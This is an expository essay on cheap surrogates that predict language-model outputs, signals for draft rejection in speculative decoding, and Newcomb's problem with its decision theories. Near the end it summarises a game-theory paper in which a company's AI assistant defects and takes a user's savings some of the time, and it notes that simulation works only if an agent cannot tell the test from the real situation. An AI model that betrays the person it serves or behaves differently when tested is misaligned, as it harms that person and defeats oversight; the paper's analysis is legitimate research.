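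Calling the full language model for every decision in a simulation of many agents takes a lot of compute, which gives researchers a reason to use surrogates. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) trained and compared five types of surrogate, from a regression on demographic data to a fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter language model. Each predicted whether a simulated person would agree with a statement, disagree or stay neutral after hearing someone else's opinion.

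The topic made more difference than the type of surrogate. All five surrogates had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.85 on whether humans will build a city on Mars within 50 years, and 0.75 to 0.77 on whether AI will cause mass unemployment. F1 is an accuracy measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1.

Surrogates with similar scores could still differ widely in the share of people they predicted would change their minds. On the unemployment topic, these predictions were off by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points. This may be partly because most of the surrogates always pick the most likely outcome. If 30% of people in a given situation change their minds, a surrogate that always predicts no change is right 70% of the time but predicts that nobody will change. Predicting single cases is a different goal from predicting overall rates, just as guessing a sampled token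 is different from matching the probabilities it was sampled from. However, in a test with 10,000 agents, opinion followed a similar overall course whatever proportion of the language-model calls Guan and colleagues replaced with a surrogate, even when they replaced all of them.

Prediction is also harder when agents interact, because a surrogate that takes over an agent's decisions makes errors that change the situations it and the other agents meet next. The same happens when a model predicts text from its own earlier output. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, with 17 agents placed around a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of the others' positions and chose to move forward, move back or stay. One run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to a language model.

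The wording of the description strongly affected what the agents did. Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini identical positions in three formats and found an average total variation distance of 0.34 between the resulting choice probabilities, compared with 0.09 when they repeated the same format. Adding irrelevant text to one format shifted the probabilities by 0.41. A surrogate given the situation but not the exact prompt could therefore be badly wrong, so the researchers trained a separate one for each format.

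All three surrogates predicted the language model's choices well on artificial arrangements of agents left out of their training. Two of them failed a check on the arrangements that arise when agents interact. For one of the two, only 5% of such arrangements passed. For most of the arrangements that failed, the language model had responded inconsistently to similar ones in the training data. Ezaki and colleagues therefore did not try those two surrogates in new runs.

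The first test also missed a fault in the third surrogate. In some arrangements from live runs, it gave agents about a 4% to 24% chance of staying put, although the language model always moved. Ezaki and colleagues corrected this, then held the surrogate's settings constant and compared it with 44 new runs of the language-model agents. The correction reduced its average error in the share of agents moving by 0.057, and its error in how closely the agents ended up aligned (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.013. However, the uncorrected version was more accurate under some of the new conditions.

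## Can a small model tell when its guess will be wrong?

A small model's uncertainty gives partial warning of its mistakes. On average, draft models are much less certain about tokens the target rejects than about those it accepts. Systems that use signals like this to decide when to stop drafting are typically 5% to 20% faster than systems with a fixed draft length. But a draft model can be confidently wrong, and it can be uncertain simply because the target is uncertain too. A mathematical condition can guarantee that two models rank the same token first, but checking it requires the target's probabilities.

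### Answering the easy cases

If a surrogate can flag its likely errors, a forecaster can run the target on the flagged cases and use the surrogate for the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction.

Suppose a surrogate predicts 75 of 100 choices correctly. It is confident in 60 cases and right in 57 of them (95%), so it is right in only 18 of the other 40 (45%). The forecaster accepts the 60 confident predictions and runs the target on the other 40 cases. If the target always makes the same choice when rerun, 97 of the 100 predictions will be right. This takes 40% of the compute needed to run the target on every case, plus the small amount the surrogate uses. Choosing the 40 cases at random would give only 85 correct predictions on average.

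A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that 80% of its predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone is not enough for selective prediction. If the surrogate in the example reported 75% confidence in every case, it would be calibrated but couldn't separate the easy cases from the hard ones. If it reported 99% for the 60 easy cases and 80% for the 40 hard ones, it would be overconfident on both but would still separate them. Selective prediction depends mainly on ranking the cases correctly, though the forecaster needs calibration to know how many errors to expect.

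### Stopping before a rejection

Speculative decoding is faster if the draft model can predict when its next guess will be rejected. Any guess after the first rejected one is wasted, but stopping too early means an extra run of the target model. *PACER* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much perfect predictions of rejection would help when a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model drafted for a 33-billion-parameter one. The best fixed draft length was nine tokens. Stopping each draft at exactly the right point instead would have cut the target model's runs from 3,047 to 1,150 and made decoding 1.4 times as fast.

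In *SpecDec++*, Huang, Guo and Wang (2024) trained a small network that uses the draft model's internal activations to estimate the chance that each guess will be accepted. The software multiplies these chances and stops drafting when the probability of at least one rejection exceeds a threshold. If the estimates for four guesses are 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that all four are accepted is 0.26 and the chance of at least one rejection is 0.74, so with a threshold of 0.7 the draft would end after the fourth guess.

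The draft model was Llama 2 7B and the target was Llama 2 70B. The method was 7.2% faster than the best fixed draft length on general instructions, 9.4% faster on grade-school mathematics and 11.1% faster on programming. Although the network was trained only on general instructions, its predictions of wrong guesses also helped on the other two tasks.

On general instructions, speculative decoding was 1.90 times as fast as the target alone with a fixed draft length and 2.04 times as fast with the network. Huang and colleagues calculated that perfect foresight would make it 2.92 times as fast, so the network achieved only about a seventh of the possible improvement. The comparison is rough because they calculated the ideal for greedy decoding but measured the other two speeds under sampling.

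Their results also show that ranking guesses well by risk can matter more than calibration. Training some versions of the network with up to 12 times the normal weight on rejections made their estimates of acceptance probabilities much worse. Yet the best of these versions generated 18.82 tokens per second on general instructions, about as fast as the best unweighted version at 18.87. It only needed a higher threshold, 0.9 instead of 0.3, to offset its exaggerated risk estimates.

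### Entropy as a warning

The entropy of the draft model's own predictions is a simpler signal that requires no training. *Draft Model Knows When to Stop* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared this entropy at accepted and rejected tokens. On AIME problems under greedy decoding, with a 1.5-billion-parameter draft for the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, it averaged 0.25 at accepted tokens and 1.30 at rejected ones. On conversation prompts under sampling, with Qwen2.5 models, the averages were 2.18 and 3.99. Accepted tokens in conversation had higher average entropy than rejected tokens in mathematics, so the same entropy can indicate likely rejection for one combination of task and models and likely acceptance for another.

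Certain words illustrate both the value of the signal and its limits.

| Proposed token | Share accepted | Draft's average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "ponents" (end of a word) | 100% | 0.01 |
| Average of all tokens | 68% | 0.38 |
| "Wait" | 53% | 1.17 |
| "Actually" | 33% | 1.52 |
| "Alright" | 22% | 1.38 |

The draft was most uncertain at the words a reasoning model often uses to change its approach. A forecaster could therefore use high entropy to flag some of these points, even if the small model can't predict what happens there. But the target accepted more than half of the draft's "Wait" proposals, so many of these warnings would be false alarms. "Actually" had higher entropy than "Alright" but also a higher acceptance rate.

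Their method, SVIP, ends a draft when the square root of the entropy exceeds 0.3, or an entropy of 0.09. Accepted tokens had an average entropy well above this, so SVIP must sometimes stop at guesses the target model would have accepted. These false alarms do little harm, because the uncertain token still goes to the target with the rest of the draft.

With QwQ, SVIP was on average 15% faster than a fixed draft length of five tokens, with gains ranging from 12% on AIME to 22% on graduate-level science questions. A common rule that adds two tokens to the next draft when every token is accepted, and removes one when any is rejected, was slower than the fixed length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the divergence between the models jumped at the rejected token but rose little in the four tokens before it. That may be why recent success was a poor predictor of how the next draft would do.

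SVIP's rule is still in use. *AutoAssumption* (2026) combines it with up to ten copied tokens per round.

### Comparing the signals

*PACER*'s own method adds a small network that reads the draft model's activations for the whole text and estimates acceptance for several guesses at a time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared it with other signals on programming problems, using the same two Llama 2 models as *SpecDec++*.

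| Method | Signal | Tokens per second | Change from fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | None | 21.20 | – |
| SpecDec++ | Network that estimates acceptance for each token | 21.17 | −0.1% |
| AdaEDL | Draft's entropy | 22.53 | +6% |
| PACER | Network that estimates acceptance for blocks of tokens | 24.20 | +14% |

SpecDec++ lost its advantage in this test because the prompts were formatted differently from those in the original study. A learned warning can therefore fail after a change unrelated to the task's difficulty. PACER's gain also depended on the task, ranging from 6% to 13% on grade-school mathematics and from 1% to 5% on news summaries. PACER was trained on programming instructions, which may partly explain the difference. Summaries also left less to gain, because the target model accepted fewer than two guesses per round on average.

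When PACER could use only the current block of guesses instead of the whole text, it slowed from 24.20 to 22.29 tokens per second. Much of the information that helped predict whether a guess would pass must therefore have come from the earlier text.

Speedups are only indirect evidence of how well a signal predicts rejection, because they also depend on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. *SpecDec++* proves that the right threshold for stopping depends on how long each model takes to run. If the draft model is very fast, continuing to draft can be worthwhile even when a rejection is more likely than not. A forecaster would set the threshold differently if a wrong prediction had serious consequences.

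### Choosing between predictors

Uncertainty estimates can also determine which prediction to use. *Hybrid Verified Decoding* (2026) first looks for a continuation to copy from earlier text and estimates how many of its tokens the target would accept. If the estimate is high enough, it sends the copied text to the target. Otherwise, a draft model writes a new continuation. *Making Every Verified Token Count* (2026) uses the draft's probabilities to estimate acceptance, much as DICE does to choose branches, and removes the least promising guesses before the target runs. For agents' actions, Ye and colleagues calculate that pursuing only high-confidence guesses increases costs much less than pursuing more guesses at every step.

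A draft's recent record is another possible signal. In *Not-a-Bandit*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave each of three targets seven drafts, each specialised in a different field. The drafts predicted well in their own fields, but their acceptance rates dropped steeply elsewhere. After each check, the software runs all seven drafts over the newly accepted text and compares their probabilities with those the target has already computed, so the target needs no extra runs. It then favours the drafts with the best record. This method was up to 46% faster on average than EAGLE-3, a general-purpose draft head. The record helps identify the right specialist for a text, but it can't predict a sudden failure at the next token.

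### Confident errors and shared uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out the draft's probabilities are, while rejection depends on how far they differ from the target's. SVIP's derivation shows where the two come apart. It starts from a standard bound, Pinsker's inequality, which gives

α ≥ 1 − √(KL(q‖p)/2),

where α is the acceptance rate, q the draft's distribution and p the target's. The divergence KL(q‖p) equals the cross-entropy between the two distributions minus the draft's entropy, H. The cross-entropy depends on the target's probabilities, which are not available during drafting. SVIP therefore assumes that it is roughly proportional to H, which turns the bound into an estimate, 1 − √(cH), where c is a constant.

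This assumption can fail in both directions. Suppose the draft model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while the target gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The draft's entropy is only 0.056, and with c = 0.18, a value from the paper, the estimated acceptance rate is at least 0.90, but the true rate is 0.11. If both models instead give each token 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 and SVIP would stop drafting, although the target would accept every guess under sampling.

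In the second case, the uncertainty is still a useful warning when predicting the target's next choice, but not when estimating the target's probabilities.

In the study of a small Llama 2 model described earlier, Abdellatif measured how closely the target's entropy tracked acceptance. Higher entropy went with lower acceptance, as expected, but only weakly, with rank correlations between −0.15 and −0.20 across the four tasks. A correlation of −0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks.

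The study probably weakened the correlation by counting the draft's lower-ranked guesses as well as its first choices. When the target is nearly certain, it tends to accept the first choice and reject the alternatives, so low entropy goes with both high and low acceptance. The correlation could be stronger for first choices alone. These figures also use the target's entropy, which an outside predictor wouldn't have. It could use the draft's entropy, but that may be high or low for reasons unrelated to the target.

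Evidence also points to miscalibration in both directions. *PACER* cites research that language models tend to be overconfident, while *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* found that drafts usually spread their probability more widely than their targets do. These findings are compatible because a draft could give its first choice 80% where the target gives its own 95%, and still be overconfident if the two choices match only 70% of the time.

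Even a signal that predicts rejection well doesn't show whether the error matters, and entropy was a poor predictor of that in the *JuDi* experiments. A forecaster who ran the target model at every uncertain token would therefore sometimes run it where the two models differ only in wording.

### When agreement is guaranteed

Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, derived a condition that rules out error under greedy decoding. If the divergence KL(p‖q) between the target and the draft is below a threshold, the two models must have the same most likely token. The threshold depends on how much more likely the target's top token is than its second.

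If there are only two possible tokens and the target model gives one a probability d higher than the other, their probabilities are (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2.

1. The draft can pick the wrong token only if it gives the target's first choice a probability of ½ or less.
2. Among such drafts, the one closest to the target gives each token exactly ½. Moving more probability to the wrong token only increases the divergence.
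3. The divergence of that draft is therefore the smallest at which an error is possible:

g(d) = ((1 + d)/2) ln(1 + d) + ((1 − d)/2) ln(1 − d).

Any draft with a divergence below g(d) must pick the right token. For a small lead d, g(d) is about d²/2, so halving the lead cuts the threshold to about a quarter.

Two pairs from earlier sections show how this works. If the target's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the lead is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.37. A draft with 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.23, which is below the threshold, so agreement is certain. If the target has 0.51 and 0.49, the threshold is only 0.0002. A draft with 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of 0.0008, which is above the threshold, and it picks the wrong token.

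The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the first target, a draft that gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001 would have a divergence of about 0.60, well above the threshold, but would still pick the right token.

With a full vocabulary, only the target's top two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, affect the threshold:

p₀ ln(2p₀/(p₀ + p₁)) + p₁ ln(2p₁/(p₀ + p₁)).

A draft model can pick a different top token from the target once the KL divergence from the target's distribution to the draft's reaches a threshold. The smallest change that can cause this error makes the probabilities of the target's two most likely tokens equal and leaves every other token's probability unchanged. The threshold is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69, however confident the target is.

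Sharma calculated the thresholds for two Qwen3 models as they answered 500 conversation prompts. The median was 0.56 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.62 for the 4-billion-parameter model, so at half of the positions a draft could differ considerably from the target and still be guaranteed to match the target's first choice. The lowest 5% of thresholds were about 0.007 or less. Allowing the draft to name two candidates raised the medians to 0.96 and 1.04. Sharma calculated these figures from the targets' distributions alone, so they show how much error the guarantee permits but not how often real drafts stay within that limit.

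A forecaster cannot use the condition as a warning before the target runs, because both the divergence and the threshold depend on the target's probabilities. Anyone who has those probabilities can already read off the target's most likely token. Measurements on past text help estimate only averages. If a draft's average divergence is 0.05, for example, it can exceed 0.5 at no more than 10% of positions, but the forecaster can't tell from the average which positions those are.

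## How accurate must a predictor be to matter in Newcomb's problem?

With the prizes in the original version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right only slightly more than half the time can make it worth taking one box. This assumes you treat your choice as evidence of what the predictor did. Under causal decision theory, the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, and under functional decision theory, it matters how the predictor achieves that accuracy. An acceptance rate can't be compared directly with the threshold because it doesn't show how the draft model's prediction would differ if the target model's output were different.

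### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first essay on it in 1969. Nozick restated it in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column. Of two boxes, Box 1 contains $1,000 and Box 2 contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only Box 2. Before you choose, a being with an excellent record of predictions has predicted what you will do. If it predicted you would take only Box 2, it put the million inside. If it predicted you would take both, it left Box 2 empty. You know all of this when you choose.

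| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick saw a strong argument for each choice. People who take one box almost always get $1 million, and people who take both almost always get $1,000, so you should take one. But the $1 million is already in Box 2 or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with an answer, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both.

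### The accuracy threshold

Nozick asked readers only to have "enormous confidence" in the being and gave no figure for its accuracy. The argument for one box needs much less than that. Let a be the probability that the being predicted one box if you take one, and b the probability that it predicted one box if you take both. The expected winnings are then

- 1,000,000a for taking one box;
- 1,000,000b + 1,000 for taking both.

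Taking one box is better if

a − b > 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the being predicts both choices with the same accuracy r, then a = r and b = 1 − r. The condition becomes 2r − 1 > 0.001, or r > 0.5005. Many of the readers who favoured one box worked out this figure. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an accuracy of 95%, at which taking one box yields 950,000 on average and taking both yields 51,000.

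The required accuracy is low because the prize in Box 2 is a thousand times as large as the prize in Box 1. In general, accuracy must exceed one half plus half the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger.

| Box 1 | Box 2, if full | Ratio | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 | 55% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 0.5 | 75% |
| $1,000 | $1,111 | 0.9 | 95% |

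The third row comes from a 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. With those prizes and a predictor that is 70% accurate, taking one box yields $1,400 on average and taking both yields $1,600. At 80% accuracy, taking one box yields $1,600 and taking both yields $1,400.

These thresholds assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to you. If you urgently need $1,000, getting it might be worth 40% as much to you as getting $1 million, while adding $1,000 to the million would be worth almost nothing. Counting the value of the million as 1, and with a predictor of accuracy r, taking one box is worth r and taking both is worth 0.4r + (1 − r). Accuracy must then exceed about 62.5% for taking one box to be the better choice.

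### Why a high hit rate can be worthless

The condition depends on the difference between a and b, which can't be calculated from a predictor's overall hit rate alone. Suppose 95% of a group take one box. A predictor that always predicts one box is right 95% of the time, but its prediction would be the same whatever you did. The table compares this predictor with two others for the same group.

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Hit rate | a − b | Value of one box | Value of both |
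|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts one box | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Equally good at both | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| Usually predicts both boxes | 40% | 90% | 42.5% | 0.3 | $400,000 | $101,000 |

The least accurate predictor in the table, which is wrong more often than right, gives you a strong reason to take one box, while the most accurate one gives you no reason to.

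A hit rate does guarantee a positive difference if it is higher than the share of people who make the more common choice. In a group of 100 with 95 one-boxers, a predictor with 96 correct predictions must have identified at least one of the five two-boxers, even if it was right about every one-boxer. The difference is therefore at least 1/5, or 0.2. If h is the hit rate and m is the share of the more common choice, the difference is at least

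(h − m)/(1 − m).

Correcting the agreement between two models for chance rests on a similar idea.

### What acceptance rates leave out

Under greedy decoding, the acceptance rate measures how often the draft model correctly predicts the large model's next token. A low rate may not be evidence of predictive ability, since even the unigram draft, which always guesses the same token, was sometimes right.

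High acceptance rates are ambiguous too. Suppose a target model reviews 1,000 applications and ends each review with "approve" or "reject", approving 900. A draft model guesses that last word correctly 92% of the time. It might have predicted every approval and only 20 of the 100 rejections, so that it guessed "approve" for 100% of the approvals and 80% of the rejections, a difference of 0.2. Or it might have been right about 92% of each group, so that those figures were 92% and 8%, a difference of 0.84. A published acceptance rate is even less informative, because it averages over every kind of token.

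Breaking the acceptance rate down by token doesn't necessarily help. The rate for a word such as "wait" or "however" measures how often the target accepted the word when the draft proposed it. For Newcomb's problem, we need to know how often the draft would have proposed the word when the target was going to write it, and how often it would have done so when the target wasn't.

When models sample their answers, a draft can have a perfect acceptance rate even though a − b is zero. Suppose a target takes one box with probability 0.9, and a draft with the same probabilities makes its own independent draw as a forecast. The acceptance rate would be 100%, but the draft would forecast one box with probability 0.9 whether the target takes one box or both, so a − b would be zero. If the two models used the same random numbers, a − b would be 1.

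Under greedy decoding, a given target always makes the same choice after the same text, so we have to change either the text or the target to see what the draft would have guessed if the target had chosen otherwise. Acceptance tests change the text, which the draft also reads, so its guess can change too. In Newcomb's problem, everyone faces the same two boxes, so the predictor has to distinguish between agents.

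An external draft model can't do this without information about the particular agent. If developers retrain the target but not the draft, the draft's guesses after any given text stay the same. This is probably part of why small LLaMA drafts did much worse with Vicuna-13B than with LLaMA-13B.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. The being has already made its prediction, so your choice can't affect what is in Box 2. If the box is full with probability f, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000f on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000f + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever f is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

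Even perfect accuracy doesn't change the argument for taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that someone who takes one box from an infallible predictor is certain to get $1 million but would still have done better by taking both.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports this view with the example of a friend who can see inside Box 2 and wants you to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise you to take both boxes whether Box 2 is full or empty. You therefore know what a better-informed adviser would recommend, even if you have no such friend.

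The usual objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders reply that the one-boxers were offered more money to begin with. Someone facing a full Box 2 chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while someone facing an empty one chooses between nothing and $1,000. On this view, taking one box doesn't make people richer, just as buying a business-class ticket doesn't, even though business-class passengers are richer on average than those in economy.

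Accuracy does matter on the causal theory if you can act before the prediction. The encyclopedia notes that a rational person might prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box. This would cause an accurate predictor to fill Box 2, and the disposition pays under the same condition as before, a − b > 0.001. Developers could similarly train a language model to take one box, but they would have to finish before the predictor collected its information about the model.

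### Evidential decision theory and self-knowledge

Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that you perform it. The calculation behind the 0.001 threshold is therefore evidential. But a and b must be your own probabilities, given everything you know, and they may be quite different from the predictor's record with other people.

Nozick doubted that a correlation was enough. In one of his examples, a man may have inherited a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a tendency towards scholarship. He would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Choosing baseball would be evidence that he doesn't have the gene, but it would be absurd to choose it for that reason, since his choice can't affect whether he has it.

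Some defenders of evidential decision theory, notably Ellery Eells, answer that self-knowledge would remove the correlation in such cases. Suppose a predictor of Newcomb choices assumes that people will choose whichever option they favour the night before. Of 100 people, 50 favour one box and 50 favour both, and 45 in each group choose the option they favoured. The predictor is right about 90 people, with a equal to 0.9 and b to 0.1. But if you know how the predictor works and remember that you favoured one box, you can be sure that Box 2 is full. Your final choice gives you no further evidence, so for you the difference between a and b is zero, and evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes.

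This argument is called the tickle defence because it assumes that the cause of the correlation produces something you can notice, like a tickle. More generally, Eells argued that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational person's choice must work through that person's beliefs and desires. If so, someone who knows their own beliefs and desires would learn nothing more about the prediction from their choice.

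Critics object that people may not know their own beliefs and desires, or may not know how these lead to a choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a deeper problem, which Brian Skyrms discovered by modelling deliberation step by step:

1. The agent starts out undecided and repeatedly shifts towards whichever option currently has the higher expected value.
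2. At first the choice is strong evidence about Box 2, so the agent shifts towards taking one box.
3. As the agent becomes surer of its choice, it also learns more about its own reasons, and the difference between a and b shrinks.
4. When the difference reaches 0.001, the two options are equally good and the shifting stops.

The agent ends up leaning heavily towards taking one box but isn't certain to do so, which means deliberation hasn't led it to the causal theory's answer of taking both. Huttegger shows that other plausible models of deliberation do lead to that answer. The two theories still sometimes conflict, but only when the agent expects to carry out its decisions imperfectly.

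The encyclopedia adds that they may disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. That could easily be true of a language model, since Freedman and Toni's regression accounted for models' choices better than the models' own explanations did. An agent like that couldn't rely on introspection to remove the correlation between its choice and the prediction.

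### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third approach. An agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the predictor ran the same function, a different output would have changed both the choice and the prediction, so the agent should take one box. If the prediction doesn't depend on the function, the agent should take both.

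All three theories can use the inequality a − b > 0.001, but they interpret the difference in different ways.

| Theory | Meaning of a − b | Value with an accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | How much taking one box would raise the chance that Box 2 is full | Always zero |
| Evidential | How much more likely a full box is, given that you take one box and everything else you know | Large, unless self-knowledge removes the correlation |
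| Functional | How much more likely a full box would be if your decision function had the output "one box" | Depends on how the predictor works |

The main difficulty for functional theory is working out its version of the difference, because this requires an account of what would follow if a function had a different output from the one it has. That is as impossible as 2 + 2 equalling 5. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same function. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two machines do the same calculation if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different ones if it means "negative".

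The 2026 blog post applies this point to functions that are merely similar. It argues that there is no answer to whether a different decision by the language model Claude Opus 4.6 would imply a different one by its successor, Claude Opus 4.7. In that case, functional theory would give no advice about any predictor except an exact simulation. Using ordinary statistical expectations to fill the gap would turn the theory into a version of evidential theory.

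MacAskill also objects to functional decision theory's advice when a predictor is almost perfect. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box contains a bomb if the predictor, who simulated you, expected you to go right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left-hand box when you can see the bomb in it, and burn to death. A reply posted under the essay defends this advice because always taking the left-hand box is the policy with the best expected result before anyone knows what the boxes contain. An agent with that policy would save $100 in almost every case and almost never see a bomb.

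### Predicting by nationality

MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to simulate anyone. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality. If its predictions are better than chance, the prizes can be set to make this a Newcomb problem. But the predictor does nothing like running your decision function, so functional decision theory would apparently recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are like this, so the theory would fail to recommend one box in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

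One reply is to accept the result, since if the predictor goes only by nationality, a Scot who takes both boxes will find Box 2 full and leave with $1,001,000. MacAskill responds that the original case for taking one box didn't seem to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation or using some other method.

The case may be less damaging to functional theory than it looks, because evidential theory often gives the same advice. Suppose a population is half Scots and half English, and 90% of Scots take one box while 90% of the English take both. A predictor that goes by nationality is right 90% of the time, and the difference between a and b across the population is 0.8. But a Scot who knows the predictor's method knows that Box 2 is full, so for them the difference is zero. The two theories recommend different choices only for people who don't know their own nationality or don't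 know how the predictor works.

Some predictors fall between a simulation and a nationality test. Suppose Scots take one box because of an argument taught in Scottish schools, and the predictor checks whether a person studied it. The prediction is then somewhat connected to how the person reasons, though it doesn't follow each step. MacAskill objects that in a series of such predictors, each slightly more like a simulation than the last, the advice of functional decision theory must change at some point because of a tiny difference.

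But any rule for choosing between two options has to switch somewhere. A shopper who always buys the cheaper of two brands can switch over a penny's difference in price, and loses almost nothing by switching slightly too early or too late. If dependence comes in degrees, functional theory would switch where the difference is 0.001, and the two options would be almost equally good just above and below that point. This defence works only if there is a way to measure degrees of dependence, which the theory's critics doubt.

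### On which side does a distilled draft fall?

Draft models also differ in how closely their guesses depend on the target. A table of common words is like the nationality test, since it reflects how people write in general, and an external model from another family is similar. A draft from the target's own family has more in common with the target, but mostly because the two learned from similar data. Running the target itself on the problem is a simulation, and an attached head comes close to that because it uses the target's activations.

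A distilled draft model is harder to classify, because it doesn't carry out the target's computation but has learned from the target's outputs. MacAskill lists knowledge of a person's past behaviour among the prediction methods that don't involve running the person's algorithm, and distillation is a way of learning from past behaviour. But past behaviour, unlike nationality, results from how the agent makes decisions.

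If the target had chosen differently, the draft's guess might also have been different, depending on what else about the target would have changed. Suppose the target would take both boxes instead of one but otherwise behave the same, and the draft's training data included nothing like Newcomb's problem. The draft would then have learned the same things and made the same guess. But if the target's choice came from a general habit of reasoning that also affected its answers to other questions, the draft might have picked up that habit during training, and its guess could then change with the target's choice.

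Developers could measure this by training two versions of a target, one that takes one box and one that takes both, and distilling a draft from each on text that doesn't mention such problems. If the one-boxer's draft predicted one box 60% of the time and the two-boxer's draft did so 55% of the time, the difference would be 0.05. That is 50 times the difference needed with Newcomb's original prizes, but only a tenth of what is needed when Box 1 holds half as much as Box 2.

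Existing results suggest that much of what drafts get right doesn't depend on the particular target. Drafts gained little from belonging to the target's family, and distillation from one T5 model also helped with a larger one. But the original threshold is so low that even a slight dependence on the target would cross it. None of these tests involved a deliberate choice between two options, so they give only a rough idea of the likely difference.

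### Targets that respond to being predicted

In tests of draft models, the target model had no payoff that depended on the predictions. But an agent that has such a payoff and knows about the predictor has a reason to change its behaviour.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of their payoff to learn what the other will do. They note that the predictor in discussions of Newcomb's problem usually follows a fixed rule, whereas both players in their games choose strategically.

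In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 of savings to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without prediction, Alice expects a defection and declines. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn exactly what it will do. A new equilibrium appears, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone:

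- Bobble makes the assistant defect 7% of the time. At that rate, simulation saves Alice 7% of $100,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs, so she is willing either to simulate or to trust blindly.
- Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly the rest of the time. A defection then succeeds one time in six and earns Bobble $25,000 on average, the same as cooperation.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation cost $1,000, the assistant would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate five times out of six. Cheaper prediction therefore changes how the predicted party behaves, but not how often the predictor is used. The original equilibrium, in which Alice declines, remains possible.

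The paper assumes that simulation is always right. A surrogate that used less compute would make mistakes. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, and Alice always consults a surrogate and trusts the assistant whenever the surrogate predicts cooperation. If the surrogate is right with probability r whatever the assistant does, cooperation earns Bobble 25,000r on average and defection earns it 150,000(1 − r). Cooperation is at least as profitable as defection only if r is at least 6/7, or about 86%. A surrogate with 80% accuracy would be far above the threshold in Newcomb's original problem, but Bobble would still earn more by defecting.

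Being predictable isn't always in the target's interest. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two partners build a successful business, and one of them protects the profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first would never agree to the partnership, and both would be worse off. A target in this position has a reason to make itself hard to predict, whereas Bobble wants its assistant to be predictable. A hit rate measured on a target with no stake in being predicted could therefore be too high or too low for a target that has one.

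Simulation also works only if the agent can't tell it from the real situation, and if the agent that Alice simulates is the one she later deals with. A distilled draft has a similar weakness. If the target behaved differently in the draft's training data than in a real decision, the draft would learn to predict the wrong behavior. However, uncertainty about whether a situation is real can support cooperation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who jointly simulate their interaction before acting, with a chance that the simulated players run a further simulation of their own. It proves that this is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, where players can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single round.

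### Targets that randomise

A target can also defeat a predictor by choosing at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. A simulator that learns only these probabilities gains nothing, but one that can also predict the robot's random numbers wins every time.

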